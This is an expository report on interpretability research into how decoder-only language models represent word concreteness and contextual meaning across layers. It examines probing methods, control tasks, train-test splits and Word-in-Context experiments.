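# Word meaning and sentence context across the layers of decoder-only language models

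## How word meaning is measured layer by layer

Decoder-only language models, such as GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise dozens of times before the model makes a prediction. Researchers want to know at which layers the vector reflects what the word means in general, and at which layers it reflects what the word means in a particular sentence. The answers vary a good deal with the method of measurement, so this report describes the methods first.

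### One word on its way through a model

Ghosh and Jiang's *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) includes the example sentence "There is a small window of opportunity". A program called a tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "window" is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row for each vocabulary item. The embedding depends only on the token, so "window" starts with the same vector here as in a sentence about broken glass. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. Most newer models add position information later.) *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a measuring instrument based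 on this fact. An electric current, a current account and an ocean current all start with the same vector for "current", so if the vectors for the three uses differ at a later layer, the surrounding words must have caused the difference.

The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention lets a position collect information from other positions in the text, giving more weight to some than to others. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in:

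$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$; $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the hidden state without overwriting it, so the original embedding stays in the sum through every layer, although later additions can cancel or outweigh it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at "small" therefore starts as a representation of "small" and ends as a prediction of what follows it.

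Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. For example, layer 12 is halfway up GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, but less than a fifth of the way up Qwen3-32B, which has 64.

In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. During training, the model predicts every token of a text at once, each from the tokens before it. A causal mask sets the attention weight on all later tokens to zero, because otherwise a position would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. In our sentence, the only text available at "window" is "There is a small window". The hidden state at that position is therefore the same at every layer whether the sentence continues with "of opportunity" or "above the sink", so no measurement there can tell the two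 uses apart. The model can combine "window" with "of opportunity" only at "opportunity" or a later token.

In other sentences, the helpful context comes before the target word. Ghosh and Jiang's test material also includes "The company's new product launch provided a brief window into their future plans", where the words before "window" already make a pane of glass unlikely, and the hidden state at "window" can reflect that. So the same measurement may succeed on one figurative sentence and fail on another merely because of word order.

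Layer-by-layer results depend on the readout position, the token whose hidden state a researcher examines. It can be the target word, the last token of the sentence, or, if a question about the word follows the sentence, the last token of that question, which Ghosh and Jiang used. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at the target word contains no information from the words after it. A later position can draw on the whole sentence, but attention first has to carry the information there. A curve over layers measured at the last token therefore reflects both the depth at which the model works out the word's meaning and the depth at which the result reaches that token.

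### A word's fixed properties and its meaning in a sentence

Static word properties are those a word has regardless of the sentence it appears in, such as how common it is, at what age people learn it, how pleasant it sounds, and how concrete it is. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed for 58 of them in *Where meaning lives*. Work on figurative language has focused most on concreteness, because figurative uses often apply a word for a solid thing to something nobody can touch.

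The standard concreteness ratings for English come from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman's *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (2014). Over 4,000 US residents, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, rated some 63,000 entries from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 raters for each. According to the instructions, a concrete word can be explained by pointing at the thing or acting it out, while an abstract word like "justice" needs other words. The researchers kept the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of raters knew. A word's concreteness norm is its average rating, such as 4.17 for "sailing", 3.34 for "atom", 2.17 for "myth" and 1.71 for "religion".

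The instructions for the norms mentioned all the senses, but raters relied mostly on sight and touch, giving "deafening" 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69. Ambiguous words are a bigger problem here. "Can" has a norm of 4.55, which fits the metal container but hardly fits the auxiliary verb. The new ratings correlate at 0.92 with an older database, yet that database places "can" much lower on its own scale. Brysbaert and colleagues attribute the largest disagreements of this sort to people having different meanings in mind. The norm for an ambiguous word therefore reflects whichever meaning occurred to the raters.

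"Window" is a highly concrete noun, with a norm above 4.5. It keeps that number in "window of opportunity", where it is plainly wrong.

*CONcreTEXT norms* (Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues, 2023) had people rate the concreteness of words inside sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, "field" means different things in "research field", in "magnetic field" and in a sentence about a field full of wheat. The English part covers 118 words in 544 sentences. When the team averaged each word's ratings over its sentences, the averages ranked the words much as the isolated norms do, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Context could still matter despite this high correlation, because averaging removes the differences between a word's sentences, and the team had also excluded idioms such as "kick the bucket". A word's most and least concrete sentences differed by less than a point on average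 when all its sentences used one dictionary sense, but by 3.89 points when they used five.

Researchers therefore have readily available labels for tens of thousands of isolated words but far fewer for words in context. *Concreteness ratings for 62,000 English multiword expressions* (Muraki, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) fills part of this gap for set phrases, but it gives each phrase a single rating regardless of the sentence it appears in. Many studies of context still use the 2014 norms. A prediction that matches the norm for "window" is wrong for the word's meaning in "window of opportunity", so a layer's score against the norms can fall because the layer represents the sentence's meaning better.

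### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. Researchers all follow much the same procedure. They run a few thousand words or sentences through the model, save the hidden state at the chosen position after each layer, and train a separate probe for each layer to predict a property such as the concreteness norm. They then test each probe on new examples and plot the scores against depth. A good score shows that the property is decodable at that layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information, a point Marques and colleagues repeat from earlier surveys of the field.

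The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results: $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more layers of artificial neurons between input and output, so it can also pick up curved relationships and combinations. Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear probes because they wanted to know what is directly accessible in a hidden state, and a more powerful probe can reconstruct information that isn't explicit there. Their probes use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty is needed because they drew 4,000 words at a time and trained on four fifths of them, while a hidden state in the largest models they tested has over 5,000 numbers. With more weights than examples, an unpenalised linear probe can usually fit any labels, even meaningless ones. Ghosh and Jiang used an MLP, and that difference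 alone means the two groups' scores can't be compared directly.

They do not compare for another reason either, which is that the groups report different statistics. Ghosh and Jiang give the Pearson correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. Tikhomirova and Wulff give $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

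The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the average every time. Suppose three words have norms of 1, 3 and 5 and a probe predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise linearly with the norms. But each prediction is one point too high, so $R^2$ is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. $R^2$ cannot exceed the square of the correlation, so an $r$ of 0.8 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.64 at best. On new examples, $R^2$ can fall below zero if the probe does worse than guessing the average.

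For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a use is literal or figurative, many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Memorised words and control tasks

A probe can be accurate even if the model has not computed the property being probed. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can memorize that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using the sentence's grammar. The probe only needs to be able to identify the word from its hidden state, which is certainly possible in the early layers.

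Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out how much of a probe's score comes from such memorising. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in every sentence. For example, "walk" might be labelled an adverb throughout the experiment. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

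On ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the ones discussed here, a linear probe for parts of speech got 97.2% right on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. An MLP probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real labels, but the MLP could learn almost any set of labels it was given. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

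Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. A curve of raw scores over depth may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the word at each layer.

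With ratings in place of categories, the usual control is to shuffle the real values among the words. Say a ridge probe for concreteness reaches an $R^2$ of 0.62 on the real norms and −0.03 on the shuffled ones. Then

$$\text{selectivity} = 0.62 - (-0.03) = 0.65.$$

Selectivity is higher than the raw score here because a probe trained on shuffled labels predicts worse than guessing the average, which makes its $R^2$ negative. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiments, the shuffled $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. With a shuffled $R^2$ of −0.58, the same raw score of 0.62 would give a selectivity of 1.20, higher than a perfect $R^2$. Selectivity of this kind is therefore not a proportion, and it can rise at a layer just because the probe trained on shuffled labels predicts worse there.

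The shuffled control also serves a different purpose from Hewitt and Liang's. Their test text contained many words from the probe's training data, so the probe could score well by memorising each word's label. When every test word is new, the split between training and test words prevents this, and the shuffled score measures overfitting instead. A study with many sentences per noun needs to keep all sentences for a given noun on the same side of the split, or the probe can again benefit from memorising.

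*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property in question, but part of speech alone can raise selectivity for concreteness. The average concreteness rating in the 2014 norms is 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives, so a probe that detects only part of speech will still predict concreteness to some extent. Shuffling the ratings across all words removes this shortcut from the control task but not from the real one, so subtracting the control score doesn't correct for it.

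A control can target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might just learn to recognise early positions. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes still outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. For a concreteness probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle ratings only among nouns, or only among words of similar frequency.

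*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions control tasks themselves. It tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels and that the probe must therefore have learned them itself. However, a hidden state that preserves the word's identity gives a probe most of what it needs to look up the label. The control score therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, as the ELMo results also suggest.

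### The narrow cone

Researchers can also compare hidden states directly, without probes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A high average similarity between the vectors for "window" in ten different sentences does not by itself show that context has barely affected them.

Hidden states are concentrated in a narrow cone rather than spread evenly in all directions. This is known as anisotropy, and it gives even unrelated words a high cosine similarity. For example, suppose each word's vector is the sum of a shared component of length 10 and its own component of length 1, which is at right angles to the shared component and to every other word's own component. The cosine between two words' own components is 0, but the cosine between their full vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99.

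Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, considers a similarity of 0.95 between uses of one word. If the vectors were spread evenly through the space, this would indicate that context has very little effect. But if two random words have a similarity of 0.99, uses of the same word are further apart than unrelated words. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words at each layer. In GPT-2, that average stays at roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbs to almost 1 at layer 12. After the correction, context matters most in the last layer, where it would appear to matter least in the uncorrected figures.

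Linear probes suffer less from this particular distortion, because the constant term $b$ absorbs whatever all the vectors share.

### The expectation from 2019, and four views since

Three studies from 2019 made "surface first, meaning later" the default expectation. Two studied only BERT, a model that fills in missing words and, unlike a decoder, uses the text on both sides of a word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that BERT's layers resolve parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They also found that semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network, but others tended to omit this when citing the work. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah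 (2019) reported surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. However, their "semantic" tasks tested properties such as the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular, and none tested which sense a word had. Ethayarajh compared BERT and ELMo with GPT-2, a decoder, and found that in all three a word's vectors vary more with context in higher layers. Together, the results fit an account in which a model starts with the word and builds up to the sentence, but only Ethayarajh's study included a decoder, and it measured how much the vectors vary rather than what they mean.

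Research on larger decoder-only models has since led to four views of where word properties end and context begins. The first keeps the order from earlier work, with word properties before sentence context. The second is that models process a word first and then predict the next one, so the middle and later layers represent the next token and no longer the current one. Some results suggest a third view, that word identity persists at every layer and context is added without replacing it. Finally, some researchers think the boundary depends on the readout, in which case reading from the end of the sentence instead of from "window" may be enough to shift it.

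## The view that word properties come first and sentence context later

A weak form of this view has to be true, because a token's embedding is the same in every sentence. The more interesting claim is that the word's general properties dominate through a large part of the network, and its meaning in the sentence dominates in the layers after that.

*Exploring Concept Depth* lends this some general support. It ranked factual, emotional and inferential tasks by complexity, and found that probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models succeed at simple tasks in shallow layers but typically need deeper layers for complex ones. However, it compares different tasks on different datasets. Ghosh and Jiang's experiment is better evidence about words, because it tests the same nouns in the same models with and without a sentence.

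### Asking a model how concrete a noun is

Ghosh and Jiang searched Wikipedia for the 19,056 nouns in the 2014 norms. They collected 50,000 sentences, with no more than 20 for any noun, then cut the set to 25,000 while keeping a broad spread of concreteness. The final set has 15,853 different nouns, or about 1.6 sentences per noun. They restricted the study to nouns partly because nouns vary most in concreteness, with a standard deviation of 1.01 in the norms, compared with 0.76 for verbs and 0.51 for adjectives.

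The prompt contains the sentence, then a question about the noun's concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5. The question ends with "what is the concreteness of the word", followed by the noun in quotation marks. The noun therefore appears twice. Its second occurrence comes after the whole sentence, so the causal mask doesn't block attention from it to any of the sentence's words. A shorter prompt contains only the question.

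Ghosh and Jiang compared the norms with both the number the model wrote in reply and the predictions of an MLP probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, each from a different developer. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the norms.

| Model | Written reply, noun alone | Written reply, with sentence | Probe, noun alone | Probe, with sentence |
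|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The probe matches the norms much more closely than the replies do, as expected, because it was trained on thousands of norms, while the model was only asked a question. Adding the sentence lowers every figure, which Ghosh and Jiang also expected because the people who produced the norms rated words without seeing them in sentences.

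The evidence for this view is how the probe's correlation changes with depth. When the noun is given alone, the correlation is high in every layer. When the noun is in a sentence, the correlation peaks in the early layers, gradually declines, then rises again near the end. This late rise is smallest in Llama, larger in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and largest in Gemma2. Ghosh and Jiang infer that early layers capture the concreteness of the word itself, while later layers increasingly reflect the sentence, including any figurative meaning, and so diverge from the norms.

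This is a reasonable argument. If deeper layers were simply harder to probe, the curve for the noun alone should fall too. But the curve falls only when the noun is in a sentence, and it does so in all four models.

The decline is fairly gentle, though. Ghosh and Jiang also report correlations for the final layer alone, which are 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen3, 0.92 for Gemma2 and 0.86 for GPT-OSS when the word is in a sentence. (Three of the four are higher than in the table, which may be because the main text describes a single split into training and test data and the appendix describes ten-fold cross-validation.) A probe can therefore recover most of the variation in the norms even from the final layer, so if sentence context does take over, much of the information about the word remains.

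### Coarse and fine differences in concreteness

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (University of Manchester, 2026) tested how fine a distinction in concreteness each layer supports. The study trained linear probes on several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3 for four tasks based on human ratings. The easiest task was to separate very abstract words from very concrete ones. The other three required finer distinctions at the abstract end of the scale, in the middle and at the concrete end.

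Probes separated the extremes of the scale with high accuracy in shallow layers, as the view predicts. Finer distinctions were harder, most of all at the abstract end and least in the middle. Across the models, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

Large differences in concreteness, such as that between "justice" and "chair", are available early, and a probe could probably detect them from rather crude cues. Finer differences become easiest to read only around the middle of the network. Ghosh and Jiang's use of an MLP instead of a linear probe may partly explain why they found an earlier peak.

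The poor results for abstract words may be due to the ratings as much as to the models. In *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues collected concreteness ratings for 5,814 verb-object phrases in English, German and Slovene. For most of the English phrases, they used two methods. Some raters scored phrases from 1 to 5, while others saw four phrases at a time and picked the most and least concrete. The two methods disagreed about which of two phrases was more concrete 43% of the time when both words in the phrases were abstract, compared with about a third of the time when both were concrete. Chance would give 50%. The Manchester probes worked on words rather than phrases, but if people have no stable ranking of abstract expressions, there is little for a probe to recover.

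The late decline in the Manchester results is a problem for Ghosh and Jiang's inference. The probes had to distinguish words with different ratings, not different uses of one word. Unless the prompts happened to use many words in unusual ways, a change of meaning can't explain the drop in accuracy.

### Why a correlation with the norms can fall

Ghosh and Jiang's labels are norms for isolated words, and a falling correlation with such norms has more than one possible cause. Let $s$ be a noun's norm and $c = s + d$ its concreteness in a particular sentence, where $d$ is the shift that the sentence produces. Suppose a late layer represents $c$ perfectly and no longer represents $s$ separately. If the shifts are unrelated to the norms, the correlation between the layer's value and the norm is

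$$r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of the norms and the shifts. Now suppose that the sentence doesn't change the noun's meaning at all, and the layer merely holds a blurred copy of the norm, $s + e$, where $e$ is random error. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

which is the same formula with error in place of shift. With 1.01 for $\sigma_s$, Llama's correlation of 0.88 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55 in either case. Shifts in meaning of around half a point on the five-point scale would produce it, and so would errors of the same size. The correlation can't distinguish a model that has understood the sentence from one that is losing track of the word.

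Ghosh and Jiang trained a new probe at each layer, always to predict the norm, so training rewards the probe for ignoring how the sentence changes the noun's meaning. If a layer held both the norm and the contextual meaning, a good probe would pick out the norm, and the correlation need not fall. A fall therefore indicates that the norm has become harder to extract, but not that the contextual meaning has replaced it.

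The sentence can also lower the probe's correlation without changing the noun's meaning. When the prompt contains only the noun and a fixed question, all the differences between hidden states come from the noun. Once each prompt includes its own sentence, the hidden states also vary with that sentence's topic, length and other features, which makes the noun's contribution harder to isolate. This would be true even if every sentence used its noun in the most ordinary sense, as most Wikipedia sentences presumably do. A fairer comparison would put an unrelated sentence before the same question. If the correlation fell just as far, the decline would have little to do with meaning.

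The models' written replies offer a rough check on the probe. If sentences change how concrete the nouns are, and the models represent that change, then the replies and the probe should both agree less with the norms, by about the same proportion. Adding the sentence lowers the correlation for written replies by 6 to 8% in all four models. For the probe, it falls by 6% in Gemma2, 10% in Llama, 11% in Qwen3 and 16% in GPT-OSS. Replies are a noisy measure and may just be less sensitive to context. Still, the gap suggests that in Llama, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, part of the probe's decline comes from something other than a change in how the model represents the noun's concreteness.

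The late rise doesn't fit the inference very well either. If the decline means that the model is adding context, the rise would seem to mean that it works out what the noun means in the sentence and then partly returns to the dictionary meaning. A more mundane possibility is that the final layers bring concreteness forward again because the model has to start its reply at the last token, and the rating the prompt asks for depends on concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang report the rise without explaining it. Their separate test with literal and figurative sentences also finds a difference from layer 2 onwards, which is hard to reconcile with context arriving mainly in the later layers.

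### The position of the noun in the prompt

Ghosh and Jiang found that the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Predictions correlated with the norms at about 0.98 when the noun was the last word, but at only about 0.80 ± 0.10 when several other tokens followed it. They attribute the drop to decoder models giving more weight to recent text.

Moving a noun a few words to the left produced a drop of about 0.18, even though the move does not make the noun more abstract. Adding a whole sentence produced a smaller drop in all four models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.16. Distance alone can evidently cause a drop of the size that Ghosh and Jiang attribute to context.

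Position also affects how to interpret the early peak. In the prompt Ghosh and Jiang settled on, only punctuation separates the noun from the last token. Attention in the first layer or two can copy information about "window" to the question mark next to it. That information is already useful, since they note that researchers had predicted concreteness from the vectors of single words for years. The early peak at the last token may therefore mostly measure how quickly a model copies information about a word to a nearby token. With more text in between, the peak might well come later.

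They chose this prompt because it gave the highest correlation with the norms. That criterion makes sense for a study of isolated words, but it is odd for a study of context because it favours the prompt under which the sentence has the least effect.

### Nouns in both the training and the test data

The dataset has 25,000 sentences and 15,853 nouns, so 9,147 sentences repeat a noun from an earlier sentence. Ghosh and Jiang trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, but don't mention keeping all the sentences for a noun in the same set. If they split the sentences at random, between about 39% and 59% of the test sentences would contain a noun that also appears in the training data. The share depends on whether the repeats are spread over many nouns or concentrated in a few.

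*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) warns that a probe can then do well by memorising each word's label. Ghosh and Jiang's prompts without a sentence would make this especially easy, because two such prompts about the same noun are identical. They produce the same hidden state at every layer and have the same concreteness rating as their label. A probe that memorised these cases perfectly and predicted the average rating for all other nouns would reach a correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 without learning anything about concreteness.

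That is still well short of 0.98, so the probe must also have predicted new nouns well. But 0.98 is suspiciously high for new nouns. Each norm depends partly on who rated the word, which no probe can predict for a word it wasn't trained on. Even the older database agrees with the norms less closely than the probe does. In *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors*, Flor (2024) found that removing less reliable ratings improved predictions, though only on data cleaned in this way, which also suggests that noise in the ratings limits how well they can be predicted. Remembered nouns would help explain the probe's high score.

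Memorising would also push the curves towards the shapes that Ghosh and Jiang observed. Without a sentence, a repeated noun is equally easy to recognise at every depth, which would help to keep the curve flat. With a sentence, the hidden states for two prompts about the same noun become less similar with depth, as more information from the two sentences reaches the last token. The noun then gets harder to recognise, and the correlation falls. Measuring how much of the pattern this accounts for would require repeating the experiment with separate nouns for training and testing.

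In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a bad train-test split distorted a probe's accuracy at layer 8. Each item in the dataset has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in training and the other in the test set, and accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Memorising hurt the probe because the near-copy it had seen in training had the opposite label. In Ghosh and Jiang's data, memorising would raise scores instead, because a repeated noun has the same label each time.

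*Measuring Memorization Effect* argues that splitting data by word is often impractical, because sentences share many words and the words that never occur in training tend to be rare. This is less of a problem here, because each sentence has one labelled noun. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) split even pairs of related words by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so if "body" was in the training set, neither "body" nor "bodies" could appear in the test set. It also discarded any pair with one word in the training set and the other in the test set.

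Ghosh and Jiang report no control task either. Their probe has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. For Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 2.3 million weights, trained on about 20,000 sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control task would suit such a probe if each noun were given a fixed random norm instead of a random label. If scores on the random norms also fell with depth when the prompt included a sentence, part of the decline on the real norms would come from memorising.

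### What ratings in context could decide

People's ratings of nouns in their sentences would distinguish a shift in meaning from a loss of information. Ghosh and Jiang had no such ratings, which they list as a limitation of the study. They cite Montefinese and colleagues in support, because concreteness in context correlates strongly, though imperfectly, with concreteness in isolation, and their probe's predictions show a similar correlation. But the correlation in Montefinese and colleagues uses each word's average over its sentences, which hides the differences between those sentences.

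The individual ratings are far more useful. Each English sentence has about 63 of them, and when Montefinese and colleagues randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' results correlated at about 0.96. A researcher could run these sentences through a model and compare each layer's predictions with both the isolated norms and the ratings in context. If the correlation with the isolated norms falls because the layer is moving towards the word's meaning in the sentence, the correlation with the ratings in context should rise or at least hold steady. If it falls because the layer is losing information about the word, the correlation with the ratings in context should fall too.

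An even stricter test would subtract each word's average from its ratings, and do the same with the probe's predictions. For "field", this would leave the difference in concreteness between a sentence about wheat and one about research. A fixed property of the word has the same value in both sentences, so it cancels out, and a layer can do well only if it represents something about the context. The probe would also need to be trained at least partly on ratings in context, because training on norms alone wouldn't teach it to predict these differences.

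There is some evidence that such ratings require both kinds of information. Montefinese and colleagues report that the best system in a 2020 competition to predict an earlier version of the ratings combined norms for isolated words with context-dependent vectors.

The dataset is small for this purpose, with only 74 English nouns in 334 sentences, and it contains no idioms. It could show whether the later layers track a noun's ordinary senses, but it would provide little evidence about idioms such as "window of opportunity".

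Knupleš and colleagues asked people whether 1,800 of their phrases were literal or figurative, and had them write a sentence containing each one. People judged abstract phrases figurative more often than concrete ones. Most raters considered "carry uncertainty" figurative and "buy oil" literal. The results also suggest that nouns are a mild test of how context affects meaning, because a phrase's concreteness depended more on its noun than on its verb. When the verb was concrete, the phrase's median concreteness rating was 4.2 with a concrete noun and 2.5 with an abstract one. The verb "carry" is rated 4.0 by itself, yet people found "carry implication" rather abstract. These ratings are for whole phrases, so they don't show how much the verb's own meaning changes. But if context changes verbs more than nouns, a layer that reflects sentence context should depart further from the norms for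 "carry" than for most of the nouns in Ghosh and Jiang's Wikipedia sentences.

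## The view that models first read a word, then turn to prediction

Probe scores for concreteness fall somewhere after the early or middle layers. This may be due to sentence context or lost information, but it may also be due to a shift toward prediction in the upper layers. The model has to turn the hidden state at "window" into a prediction of the next token, so it might work out what "window" means in its lower layers and use its upper layers to prepare the prediction. If so, a word's meaning, including its meaning in the sentence, should at first become easier to decode with depth and then become harder.

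The way decoders work makes this view plausible. The model uses a hidden state to predict the next token, and later positions can also collect information from it through attention. They can do so only in the remaining layers, so this second use shrinks with depth, and after the last layer the hidden state is used only for prediction.

### The idea's origin in a six-layer model

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer architecture on the same text for three tasks: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens as BERT does, and translating. They then estimated how much the hidden state at each layer reveals about the current token and about the token the model has to predict. Hidden states with 512 numbers are too complex for a direct estimate, so they sorted 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most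 frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters of similar states. The mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$ is

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

which is zero if knowing the cluster says nothing about the token, and grows as the cluster narrows the token down.

In the next-token model, deeper layers held less information about the current token and more about the next one. The masked model also lost information about the current token at first, but regained it in the top two layers, where it had to reproduce that token. The translation model lost much less information about the current token. Only the task differed between the models, so the task must have caused these differences.

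This experiment measured which token was at a position, not what it meant. The clusters reflect only the most prominent differences between hidden states. If the upper layers arrange states mainly by the predicted token, the clusters will reflect the prediction, even if a trained probe could still find the current token. The fall therefore shows that information about the current token became less prominent, but that information may still be present.

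### The Word-in-Context test on Llama 2

*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test the idea directly on word meaning in a large decoder. It used Llama 2, which is now several generations old, but the experiment is still the main evidence for this view.

They used Word-in-Context, a benchmark that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published in 2019. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, the answer is "no" if "bank" appears in one sentence about a river and another about savings. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 80%.

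Liu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences at each layer, without training a probe, and counted the answer as "same" if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each layer on 638 items and tested it on another 1,400. Separate thresholds matter because typical similarities vary so much with depth. For plain sentences, the best threshold was 0.95 at layer 1 and 0.30 at layer 8. They also standardised the hidden states to correct for the narrow cone, which raised the best scores by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

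This method fits only one number per layer, so it can memorise almost nothing about individual words. But cosine similarity depends on the whole hidden state. If a few directions encode a word's sense and many others encode other information, the similarity may mostly reflect that other information.

The experiment had four inputs:

- In the plain sentence, such as "the bank of the river", the hidden state comes from "bank". The causal mask hides "of the river" at that point.
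- In the repeated sentence, "the bank of the river the bank of the river", it comes from the second "bank", which can draw on the whole first copy.
- The third input is the same repeated text, but the hidden state comes from the token just before the second "bank".
- The prompt quotes the sentence and asks what "bank" means in one word. The hidden state comes from the final colon, where the model is about to answer.

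The table gives the best results for the three inputs with published accuracies, along with BERT-large.

| Input | Best accuracy | Best layer | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain sentence | 63.6% | 11 of 32 | 66.8% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2, repeated sentence | 68.1% | 8 of 32 | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| Llama 2, prompt | 72.7% | 21 of 32 | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| BERT-large, plain sentence | 71.0% | 22 of 24 | 70.7% | 71.5% |

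At the target word, accuracy rises through the lower layers and then falls, whether the sentence appears once or twice, but it stays above chance even in the top layer. BERT-large peaks near its last layer, as expected for a model trained to restore the current word. With 1,400 test items, sampling error is about ±2.5 points, so the difference between layers 8 and 11 may not be meaningful. The more informative result is that both peaks are in the lower part of the network.

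### Meaning at the positions that predict it

Accuracy at the target word falls in the upper layers, while accuracy at the preceding token and at the prompt's colon rises with depth. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding of the current word weakens while prediction improves.

The token before the second "bank" is "the". In the lower layers, its hidden state mostly represents "the" itself. But the same phrase appeared just before, so the model can predict that "bank" comes next, and by the upper layers the state at "the" has started to represent "bank". The colon in the prompt is similar. It has no relevant meaning of its own, but the model has to turn the colon's hidden state into a word for what "bank" means. In both cases, the meaning becomes readable at the position where the next prediction requires it.

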